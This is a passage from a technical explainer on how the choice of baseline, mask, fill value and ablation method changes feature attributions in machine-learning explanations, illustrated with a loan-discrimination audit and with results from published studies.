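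A **mean** baseline gives a score near zero to any feature whose value is close to average, so an applicant with average income gets no attribution for income. The mean may also be an impossible input. If 40% of applicants have the value 1 for a binary protected feature and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.4, a value no applicant has. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, raise the same concern about weather models: the average of many variables is often a state that the atmosphere never takes, and a model trained on realistic states may not handle it sensibly.

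A **blurred** baseline replaces each pixel of the input with an average of its neighbours. Blurring barely changes pixels in the middle of an even patch, so they get low attribution scores, while pixels at the patch's edges get high ones. A uniformly brown mole, for example, would show up as an outline.

A **uniform noise** baseline gives each pixel a random value. Some input pixels will match their baseline values by chance and be missing from the attribution map. Averaging over many random baselines removes these gaps.

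Another kind of noise baseline adds Gaussian noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does, but averaging over these baselines can mislead. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its input and baseline values. Noise centred on the input makes that difference positive as often as negative, so over many draws every feature's average score approaches zero, including that of the protected feature with a weight of −2. Completeness still holds, because the average output for the noisy baselines equals the output for the input, and the scores should therefore sum to zero.

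The **maximum-distance** baseline sets every feature as far from its original value as the valid range allows, so no feature equals its baseline. For a 0-or-1 column it always picks the other value, which is what the loan audit needs. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such an image carries a lot of information about the original, so it does not represent missing information. The baseline also jumps in the middle of the range. A pixel of 0.49 gets the baseline 1, while its neighbour at 0.51 gets the baseline 0. If the network's output rises by the same amount as the brightness of either pixel, they score −0.51 and +0.51, though nobody could tell them apart by eye.

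With an **opposite-class** baseline, the auditor compares a refused applicant with an approved one. Any feature with the same value for both applicants gets an attribution of zero, so the result depends heavily on which approved applicant the auditor chooses. In the loan model, the approved applicants (3, 1) and (1, 0) both score 1, which is 2 points more than the refused applicant. All 2 points are attributed to income if the baseline is (3, 1), and to the protected feature if it is (1, 0).

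### Averaging over real examples

Expected Gradients, a variant that Erion and colleagues introduced, replaces the single baseline with a set of examples, typically the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues write it as

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where each draw picks a random example x′ from the data and a random position α between 0 and 1 on the line from x′ to x. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the data. The method needs more samples to settle than Integrated Gradients with one baseline, because it averages over the examples as well as the path.

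No single colour or value is now invisible, which makes this the most appealing of the standard options for images. The result does depend on who is in the data, however. In the loan model, if a share q of the examples have x₂ = 1, the refused applicant's score for the protected feature is −2(1 − q). With a half-and-half dataset that is −1. If 90% of the examples come from the applicant's own group, it is −0.2, and if all of them do, it is 0. The model's penalty is 2 throughout. (SHAP's background data raises a similar problem.)

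Averaging can also hide large effects that cancel out. In the linear model, an applicant with average income scores 0 for income, even though comparisons with richer and poorer applicants may give large scores of opposite sign. The spread of scores over the examples would show this, but the usual output is only the average.

### Baselines for text

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that it corresponds to no actual word, but they justify it on the grounds that training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words, so all zeros is the limiting case of an unimportant word. For their translation network, they set every embedding to zero except those of the markers for the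 start and end of the sentence. The scores for these markers were always zero because they were the same in the input and the baseline.

Two common alternatives are the padding token and the mask token. Software adds padding tokens to short texts to bring them up to a standard length. Models usually learn to skip padding, so a text made only of padding is an unusual input when the model has to process it. The mask token marks a blank. Models trained to fill in blanks can process it, though a text made only of blanks would still be unusual for them. Many chatbots' underlying models have no mask token.

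Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a word's attribution score. Suppose a lender's model assigns a number to each word's embedding in a letter and adds the numbers up, with higher totals counting towards refusal. Let "divorced" be worth 0.3, the zero embedding 0 and the mask token 0.4. "Divorced" then scores 0.3 against the zero embedding, which counts towards refusal, but −0.1 against the mask token, which seems to help the applicant. Switching to the mask token lowers every word's score by 0.4, so the words stay in the same order but any score between 0 and 0.4 becomes negative. In a real language model, each word's effect also depends on the other words, so the order can change too.

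### Changing the path

Any path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy completeness. In the earlier example f = x₁·x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½. If x₁ changes first and x₂ second, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the full 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but they acknowledge that averaging over every possible order also does so. SHAP approximates this average, which can give different scores from the straight line. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the straight line gives x₁ the whole score of 1, while averaging over orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

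Researchers have proposed many other paths for images, mostly to get cleaner maps. Guided Integrated Gradients first moves the pixels with the smallest slopes. Blur Integrated Gradients gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the picture. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the difference between image and baseline into layers of detail and adds the coarse layers before the fine ones.

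On such a path, the value of a pixel that matches the baseline may change and then return, which can give the pixel a non-zero score through its interactions with other pixels. This doesn't help with the loan model, where x₂ affects the output separately from the other features. The score of any such feature is its effect at the end of the path minus its effect at the start, so if x₂ = 1 at both ends, its score is zero on every path.

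### How large the differences are in experiments

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that an Inception v4 network had classified correctly, but did not name a best baseline. For each baseline, they removed the highest-scoring pixels and recorded how far the network's output fell. Uniform noise and samples of the training data did better than most of the others. A blurred baseline did just as well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random map.

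Loan applications are tables of values, so an early study of tabular data by Haug, Zürn and colleagues, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), is closer to an audit. They used five datasets, including 50,000 credit card transactions and the records of 7,214 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They combined six types of baseline with four attribution methods, replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much accuracy the model lost. No baseline was best in every case. Uniform noise and maximum distance baselines often did no better than a random control, while constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines were usually competitive.

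Uniform noise did well on photographs but badly on tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that random values in a table produce combinations no real record has. Their preprocessing may also have made some of the better baselines more alike. They rescaled every continuous column to a mean of zero, so a zero baseline in those columns was in effect a mean baseline. The models were small by today's standards (a network with one hidden layer and a support vector machine), and the results were published as curves instead of a table of scores. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of baseline matters than of how much it matters.

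In a more recent study, Kim and colleagues used three attribution methods and three baselines to explain a ResNet-18 network's output for 500 ImageNet photographs. They scored each attribution map by the network's confidence as they restored pixels in order of importance, minus its confidence as they removed them, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
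|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Integrated Gradients nearly doubles its score when a blurred baseline replaces the zero baseline. Kim and colleagues present this as a weakness, since the score of their own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, varies much less. Their method leads Integrated Gradients by 0.189 with the zero baseline, which they used for Integrated Gradients in their main comparison, but by only 0.010 with the blurred baseline. Most of the larger lead therefore came from a baseline that suits Integrated Gradients badly. With the mean baseline, Guided Integrated Gradients outscores both methods.

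### Baselines as questions

Many researchers don't regard this variation as a fault, because they think the choice of baseline determines which question the attribution answers. Higgs and colleagues describe an example from Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to estimate the year's global mean temperature from a map of temperatures and explained its output for 2022. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attribution explains why the network's estimate was 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and it highlights the tropics and subtropics, where the sun is strongest. With the average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, it explains why 2022 was warmer than pre-industrial times and highlights land and mid-latitude oceans. With 2025 as the baseline, it explains a difference of only 0.3°C, and the scores are small. The maps don't contradict each other, and all of them are useful to a climate scientist.

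Higgs and colleagues also provide evidence that an attribution can be right or wrong once the question is fixed. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate what several attribution formulas should give without using the network. For nearly every method, the sizes of the network's scores correlated with the reference built from the matching formula at between 0.86 and 0.99. Against a reference of a different type, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Anyone who thought all the methods answered the same question would see such a low correlation as a failure.

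The defence is sound as an account of what the scores mean, but an auditor usually has a question before choosing a method. Suppose the auditor has to find out whether the refused applicant would have been treated differently with the other value of the protected feature. The baseline must then be (1, 0), the same person with only that entry changed, and the protected feature scores −2. The baseline (2, 1) instead shows how the applicant falls short of a borderline applicant in the same group. That may be useful advice for the applicant, but it can't count as evidence about discrimination. Any baseline that matches the applicant on the protected feature is wrong for this audit, even if it would be reasonable elsewhere.

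Fixing the question this way also makes Integrated Gradients unnecessary. When only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, by completeness that feature receives the entire difference in output, for a neural network as much as for a linear score. The auditor could get the same number by running the model twice and subtracting. Integrated Gradients is useful when the question involves many features at once, such as why this applicant scored lower than a typical one. Every feature then needs a baseline value, and each value can affect the other features' scores. In the multiplication example, the score for x₂ doubled when only the baseline value of x₁ changed.

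An auditor testing whether a protected feature mattered can choose among several baselines, and proxies also complicate that choice. If the auditor changes the entry for ethnic origin but leaves the postcode alone, the comparison misses the postcode's effect as a proxy. If the auditor changes both, someone has to decide which postcode the comparison person would have had.

### Recent ways to choose or avoid a baseline

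Morasso and colleagues want to take the choice of baseline away from the user. They argue that a neutral input is one about which the model is undecided, so the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely. It should be the boundary point closest to the input, and it should resemble the training data. The algorithm they tested for finding such points located the boundary well on synthetic datasets, including simulated brain images.

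In the loan model, the boundary consists of the points where x₁ = 2x₂. If x₂ has to be 0 or 1, as in the data, the candidates are (0, 0) and (2, 1). The refused applicant, at (1, 1), is closer to (2, 1), so the rule selects the baseline that hides the protected feature. If x₂ may take any value, the nearest point is (1.2, 0.6), and the protected feature gets 80% of the total, but this share depends on the units. If the bank records income in hundreds of thousands of pounds instead of tens of thousands, the share falls to about 4%, even though no decision changes. Morasso and colleagues did not test yes-or-no columns, so their claims don't cover this case, but protected features are usually recorded in such columns.

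*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference by the model's output instead of its input. The reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. This represents no information without requiring anyone to decide what an empty input looks like. The method changes the input step by step until the model's prediction approaches that state, and adds up the gradients along the way. On a ResNet-18 network, it scored 0.597 on a test of whether the size of the attribution scores matches changes in the model's confidence, against 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients did better on the standard insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests also used blurring.

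Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the user still has to choose the reference prediction and that the path depends on how the input is represented. Many inputs can produce an undecided prediction, and the algorithm's step limits and smoothing penalties help determine which one it reaches. The smoothing penalties only make sense for images. Without them, the algorithm would move toward (1.2, 0.6) on a two-class version of the loan model, and that point would depend on the units in the same way.

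Another approach keeps the baseline but removes the factor that produces the zeros. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, leave out xᵢ − x′ᵢ altogether. At each step along the path they take the change in the model's output and share it among the features, giving larger shares to features with steeper slopes. Feature i's share is

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

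where gᵢ is its slope and τ is a setting that controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. They recommend τ = 3. In the loan model, the protected feature then gets 73% of the change and income 27%, even with the baseline (2, 1). The protected feature no longer vanishes when its value matches.

The baseline still matters because it determines the path and the total attribution to divide among the inputs. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines and found that different constant colours gave similar accuracy, while the effect of the other baselines depended on the network. When they replaced the zero baseline with Gaussian noise, the overlap between the map and the object's outline fell from 0.132 to 0.032 for EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 for ResNet-101.

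A more serious drawback for an audit is that the formula's shares are all positive, so at any given step every feature's attribution has the same sign. With the baseline (0, 0), the applicant's income gets an attribution of −0.27, although it raised the applicant's score. Because exp(0) = 1, a feature with zero slope also gets a share. If the bank's form had a third column that the model ignored, such as a reference number, that column would receive about 16% of the attribution for the refusal.

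## What the choice of mask changes

Removal-based methods replace part of the input in one step and record how the output changes, whereas Integrated Gradients moves gradually from a baseline to the input. Most removal-based methods work without the model file.

The user chooses which parts to remove together (the mask), what to put in their place (the fill value), and how to summarize the output changes as one score per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 published methods with a similar list of choices, but it includes the grouping of parts in the summary step and lists separately which quantity a method tracks, such as the prediction or its error. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

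### Five methods and their settings

**Occlusion** covers one patch of an image at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian but not its ball, the network's top guess became "tennis ball". The auditor chooses the size of the square, the step between positions and the fill. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant that fills the square with random pixels.

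Zeiler and Fergus don't give the size of the square or the step in their description of the test. For a later comparison, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image, that makes 441 positions. A pixel near the centre falls under 64 different squares, so whoever runs the test also has to decide how to combine 64 results into one score.

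**LIME** fits a simple model to the effects of many random removals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give these steps for an image:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of superpixels and record the model's output. Repeat this N times.
3. Weight each altered image by exp(−D²/w²), where D is its distance from the original and w is the kernel width.
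4. Select K superpixels and fit a weighted sum to the outputs. The fitted weights are the scores.

LIME's settings are the segmentation into superpixels, the fill value, N, w and K. Published descriptions of LIME differ on the fill value. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey, while *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME as filling each superpixel with an average of neighbouring pixels. For tabular data, Covert and colleagues report that LIME replaces a removed category with a different one, so a 0-or-1 protected feature always gets the other value. This avoids the false zero attribution that occurs when the baseline equals the feature's actual value.

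**RISE** also removes parts at random, but it doesn't fit a model. Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off with equal probability, then smoothly enlarge the grid to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The resulting mask dims the switched-off areas to zero. A pixel's score is the average output over all masks, with each mask weighted by how much of that pixel it keeps. The team used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The settings are the grid size, the probability of keeping a cell, the number of masks and the fill. The grid is coarse because removing single pixels independently can cause erratic outputs and would require far more masks.

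**Meaningful Perturbation** searches for one good mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, minimise

λ · (amount removed) + (output for the altered image),

so the search looks for a small area whose removal lowers the output a lot. In a reversed version, it looks for the smallest area that keeps the output high. The search follows gradients, so an examiner without the model file can't run it. It has many settings: λ, the fill, the resolution of the mask, a penalty for ragged masks, a random jitter, the number of search steps and the starting mask.

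**SHAP** uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in group S keep their values. With d features, feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. This is the same as restoring the features one at a time, recording the change in output when i comes back, and averaging over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee prove that a LIME-style fit also gives Shapley values if it uses the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s)·s·(d − s)] for each mask that keeps s features, where C(d, s) is the number of such masks. Their version, Kernel SHAP, therefore takes the kernel width out of the user's hands. The user still chooses the background data and the number of samples.

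### One model, several answers

Take the model

f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃,

with all three inputs equal to 1 and a fill value of 0. The output is 1.3. Removing x₁ alone changes nothing, because x₂ still holds the maximum at 1. Removing x₂ alone changes nothing either, while removing x₃ lowers the output by 0.3. Removed singly, x₃ looks like the only feature that matters, but removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1.

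The Shapley calculation starts with all three features at 0 and restores them in random order. Whichever of x₁ and x₂ is restored first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5, while x₃ scores 0.3. The table compares these scores with those from the other methods, treating each feature as one removable part.

| Method, with a fill value of 0 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
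|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| LIME, kernel so narrow that only single removals count | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| LIME, all eight masks weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| RISE, each feature kept half the time | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Changing only the kernel width moves LIME from the one-at-a-time answer to the Shapley answer. RISE's scores are average outputs rather than changes in output, so even a feature that the model ignored would score 0.9.

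Meaningful Perturbation's result depends on λ. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the deletion search removes exactly x₁ and x₂. Below 0.3 it removes everything, and above 0.5 it removes nothing. The reversed search keeps at most one of x₁ and x₂, since keeping the other as well adds nothing to the output. Whichever feature it drops looks unnecessary, and the starting mask may determine which one it drops.

If the fill value is 1 instead, removing a feature replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output stays at 1.3 for every mask. The single effects, the joint effect and the Shapley values are all 0. With a fill value of 2, removing x₁ raises the output by 1, so a feature that increased the output now appears to decrease it.

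Redundant evidence of this kind is likely in an audit, because a protected feature often has several proxies. Suppose f is a risk score, x₁ is a marker for a deprived postcode, x₂ is a marker for speaking a minority language at home, and x₃ records missed payments. An auditor who removes one entry at a time would report that neither postcode nor language affected the score. That is true of each marker removed alone, which leaves the score at 1.3, but the two markers together account for 1.0 of it.

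Removing the proxies together would fix this, but the auditor must first suspect which features are proxies. A 15-column application form has 105 pairs of columns and 32,767 possible groups. SHAP covers all the groups in principle, but it divides the credit among redundant features. If the maximum included four proxies instead of two, each would score 0.25, and missed payments would rank first again. The four scores would still add up to 1, so an auditor using SHAP should add up the scores of related features before ranking them.

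In a photograph, the size of the patch does the grouping. If any one of the ruler's markings is enough to make the clinic's network suspicious, a patch that covers a single marking will have no effect, and only a patch as long as the ruler will reveal the dependence. (The next section reports how much patch size changes real heatmaps.)

### Filled inputs are strange inputs

Training does little to constrain how a model responds to out-of-distribution inputs. Photographs with a black square in them or covered in noise are usually out of distribution. So is a loan application with 35 years of credit history after the auditor has changed the applicant's age from 60 to 25. The change in output then reflects both the lost information and the model's reaction to an odd input, and the score doesn't separate the two. A fill can also add new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier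 may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Because a convolutional network slides filters over a complete grid of pixels, it can't process an image with missing patches, so the researchers had to black them out. A vision transformer cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers tagged with the patch's position. It can process any number of tokens, so the researchers dropped those for the removed patches.

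ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, even when Jain and colleagues removed the least prominent patches first. With half of each image blacked out at random, many of its predictions fell into a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image removed, most of its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. ViT-S often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed, it tended to choose a related class.

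They then ran LIME with eight fill colours, from black and white to pure red and blue, and measured how much the top-ranked patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. An auditor who switched the fill from black to blue would in effect get a new explanation of the same prediction. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, agreement was perfect because there was no fill colour to vary. Removing that setting is valuable, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

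The main comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. It was still far less biased than ResNet-50, so part of the advantage comes from the architecture. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. The bias in ResNet-50 also appeared with average-coloured and random fills and with other patch sizes, though it was weaker for very large patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more recent examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies and vision transformers classify correctly once the masked tokens are dropped.

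An auditor cannot choose the architecture of someone else's model. Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out largely removed the bias. But retraining produces a different network, and a finding about it may not hold for the one the clinic uses.

### Blurring and repainting

Blur is a popular fill because it avoids hard edges. Fong and Vedaldi preferred it after finding that a search with a constant or random fill can exploit quirks of the network. In one photograph, the search left a pole unmasked and drew sharp patterns in the sky, which lowered the network's score just as well. They added the jitter and the penalty for ragged masks to discourage such solutions.

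The drawback of blurring is that it leaves information behind, as with the evenly brown mole earlier. Covert and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully remove features, and that large, smooth objects such as mountains survive it. When Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs, they could still roughly tell what many showed. Blurring reduced ResNet-50's bias but didn't eliminate it.

Generative inpainting replaces the removed area with content that a second model generates to fit the rest of the picture. The result looks natural, but the explanation then depends on the second model, its training data and its random seed, and each masked image takes longer to produce. The second model may also restore what the auditor removed. If it was trained on clinic photographs in which suspicious moles usually have a ruler beside them, it could fill the gap with another ruler. The audited network's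 output would then hardly change, so the ruler would appear unimportant.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether any common fill both removes information and keeps images ordinary. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell, and strangeness by the distance, in the network's internal representation, to the nearest ordinary image. None of the fills they tested, including inpainting, did well on both measures. Those that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. They propose generating a fill image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off, but the auditor must generate a new fill image for every model.

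### Background data or conditioning

The same choice arises when SHAP is used on tabular data, where the value that replaces a removed feature may or may not have to be plausible given the features that remain. Lundberg and Lee's definition requires it to be plausible. It sets v(S) to the model's average output over inputs that share the kept values, which is called conditioning. These averages are hard to estimate, so in practice Lundberg and Lee assume that features are independent, which lets the software draw replacements from the background data regardless of the kept values. Covert and colleagues report that the SHAP software does this by default. Sarpong and Commey note that, in general, the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

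The features in an audit are rarely independent, since a proxy is useful to a model because it tracks the protected feature. In an extreme case, a postcode marker x₁ and a protected feature x₂ are both 1 for half of the applicants and both 0 for the rest. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores the protected feature. For an applicant with both values at 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

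| Model | Replacement | Postcode marker | Protected feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | Background data | 0.5 | 0 |
| f = x₁ | Conditioning | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| f = x₂ | Background data | 0 | 0.5 |
| f = x₂ | Conditioning | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditioning gives both models the same scores because it uses only applicants who could exist, and the models produce the same outputs for all of them. Drawing from background data distinguishes the models, but only by testing them on applicants with mismatched values, who appear nowhere in the data. A real neural network might behave erratically on such applicants.

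Covert and colleagues favour conditioning, arguing that it is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard rules of probability. For an audit, the better choice depends on the allegation. Background data is suited to testing whether the model reads the protected feature. When the allegation is that outcomes track the protected group, however, the zero in the first row of the table is falsely reassuring. Conditioning detects this link, but it does so by crediting a feature that the model never reads, which a provider could fairly dispute.

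In a further shortcut, Lundberg and Lee assume that the model is linear and fill each removed feature with its mean. Like a mean baseline, this can erase a feature's effect from the explanation. In the earlier example, the risk score was min(0.2x, 1), and the applicant had eight missed payments and a score of 1. Suppose half the people in the background data have no missed payments and half have sixteen. The model's average output over them is 0.5, so missed payments get an attribution of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The mean number of missed payments is eight, so filling with the mean gives an output of 1 and an attribution of 0. A later section covers how an auditor could exploit the make-up of the background data.

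### Removing internal parts of language models

Researchers also use removal to find which internal parts of a language model carry out a task. These parts are often attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To remove a head, researchers replace its activations, the numbers it outputs, with other values. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen text.

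As with baselines, zero is not automatically neutral, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for activations. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean-ablating a set of heads linked to reasoning lowered the model's benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. Mean-ablating a comparison set did the same, so this result does not show that the reasoning heads mattered more than the comparison heads.

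Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing part of a model can harm its performance. The first is deletion, where the model loses information it needed. The second is spoofing, where the replacement adds misleading information, either because it resembles the value from a different input or because it is inconsistent with the model's other activations. To reduce spoofing, they replace the part with the constant that harms performance least.

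They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling. By their reasoning, most of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a method that keeps the sentence and swaps in random names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the best constant. Name-swapping is a sensible reference, but its ranking isn't known to be correct, and it works only for tasks where such a swap is possible.

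Whether the replacement value changes a conclusion depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zeros with average activations when removing units linked to grammar in seven language models. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were close to zero in the five models, so the two replacement values were nearly the same, but in GPT-2 the averages were often further from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school maths problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the variation between samples. Researchers can check the average activations first to see how much the choice could matter.

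The choice of which part to remove can matter more than the choice of what replaces it. In a transformer, the last step of each attention block mixes the outputs of its heads. A programmer can zero a head before or after this step, but afterwards the slice that looks like one head contains contributions from all of them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two versions on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Zeroing after the mixing step is a mistake because it doesn't isolate a head, but a report could truthfully describe either version as zero ablation.

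In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five language models for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. Researchers can test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, or only the connections that the search selected. This choice is harder to call a mistake, but keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

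Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy inside these models as in the max example. They extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of rare or common words. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words, which would normally suggest separate mechanisms. But connections found with one type of word also worked for the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. They attribute this to backup routes in the models, which make many connections individually dispensable, so the search has to keep some and discard others. A connection left out of the result may therefore still have a role, as with x₁ and x₂.

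## How much explanations change when a setting changes

### Ways to compare two explanations

Whether two explanations look alike depends partly on the measure used to compare them. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the features. An examiner ranks the features by the size of their scores in each explanation, finds the difference dᵢ between feature i's two ranks, and computes

1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

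where n is the number of features. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1.

Structural similarity suits heatmaps because it compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. It makes no sense for data from an application form, whose columns don't have neighbours the way pixels do.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define feature agreement as the number of features that appear in both explanations' top-k lists, divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the same count by the number of distinct features across the two lists. Two lists of three that share two features therefore have a feature agreement of 0.67 and a Jaccard index of 0.5. Sign agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in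 both explanations.

Suppose an auditor explains one loan refusal with four settings, and positive scores push towards refusal.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Setting D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Debts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Years in job | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
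| Rank correlation with A | | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap with A | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-3 sign agreement with A | | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Under setting B, income replaces postcode as the main reason for the refusal, yet the rank correlation is 0.9. Setting C only swaps the two least important features, which hardly anyone would care about, and also gives 0.9. Under setting D, postcode appears to have helped the applicant, but the correlation is 1 because the ranking ignores signs.

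Rank correlation becomes less informative as forms get longer. If postcode fell from first place to last and every other feature moved up by one, the correlation would be 0 on a form with five columns and 0.71 on a form with twenty.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. Of these, 21 named a different set of top features, 19 a different sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features, such as salary and credit score. Nearly all thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

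Auditors usually have a feature of concern from the start, so it is most useful to record that feature's rank and sign under each setting, and whether it stays on the list people will read. The overlap in top features between settings is the next most useful measure, because people will notice an unexpected proxy only if it reaches that list. A correlation over all features is less useful because it mostly reflects features the auditors didn't ask about.

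### Changing one setting at a time

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of sensitivity to settings. They used the same 1,735 photographs as in their noise test, all of which their four image networks classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, produced by adversarial training. For each photograph, they made a reference map, changed one setting and measured how similar the new map was to the reference. The table gives the average structural similarity.

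| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 copies to 100–800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch of 53 pixels to 52 or 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patch of 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

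The noise level σ was 0.15 throughout the first row, so the differences there are random error. These differences were large for the ordinary networks at 50 copies, the commonly recommended number. For one photograph, the similarity for ResNet-50 was only 0.36.

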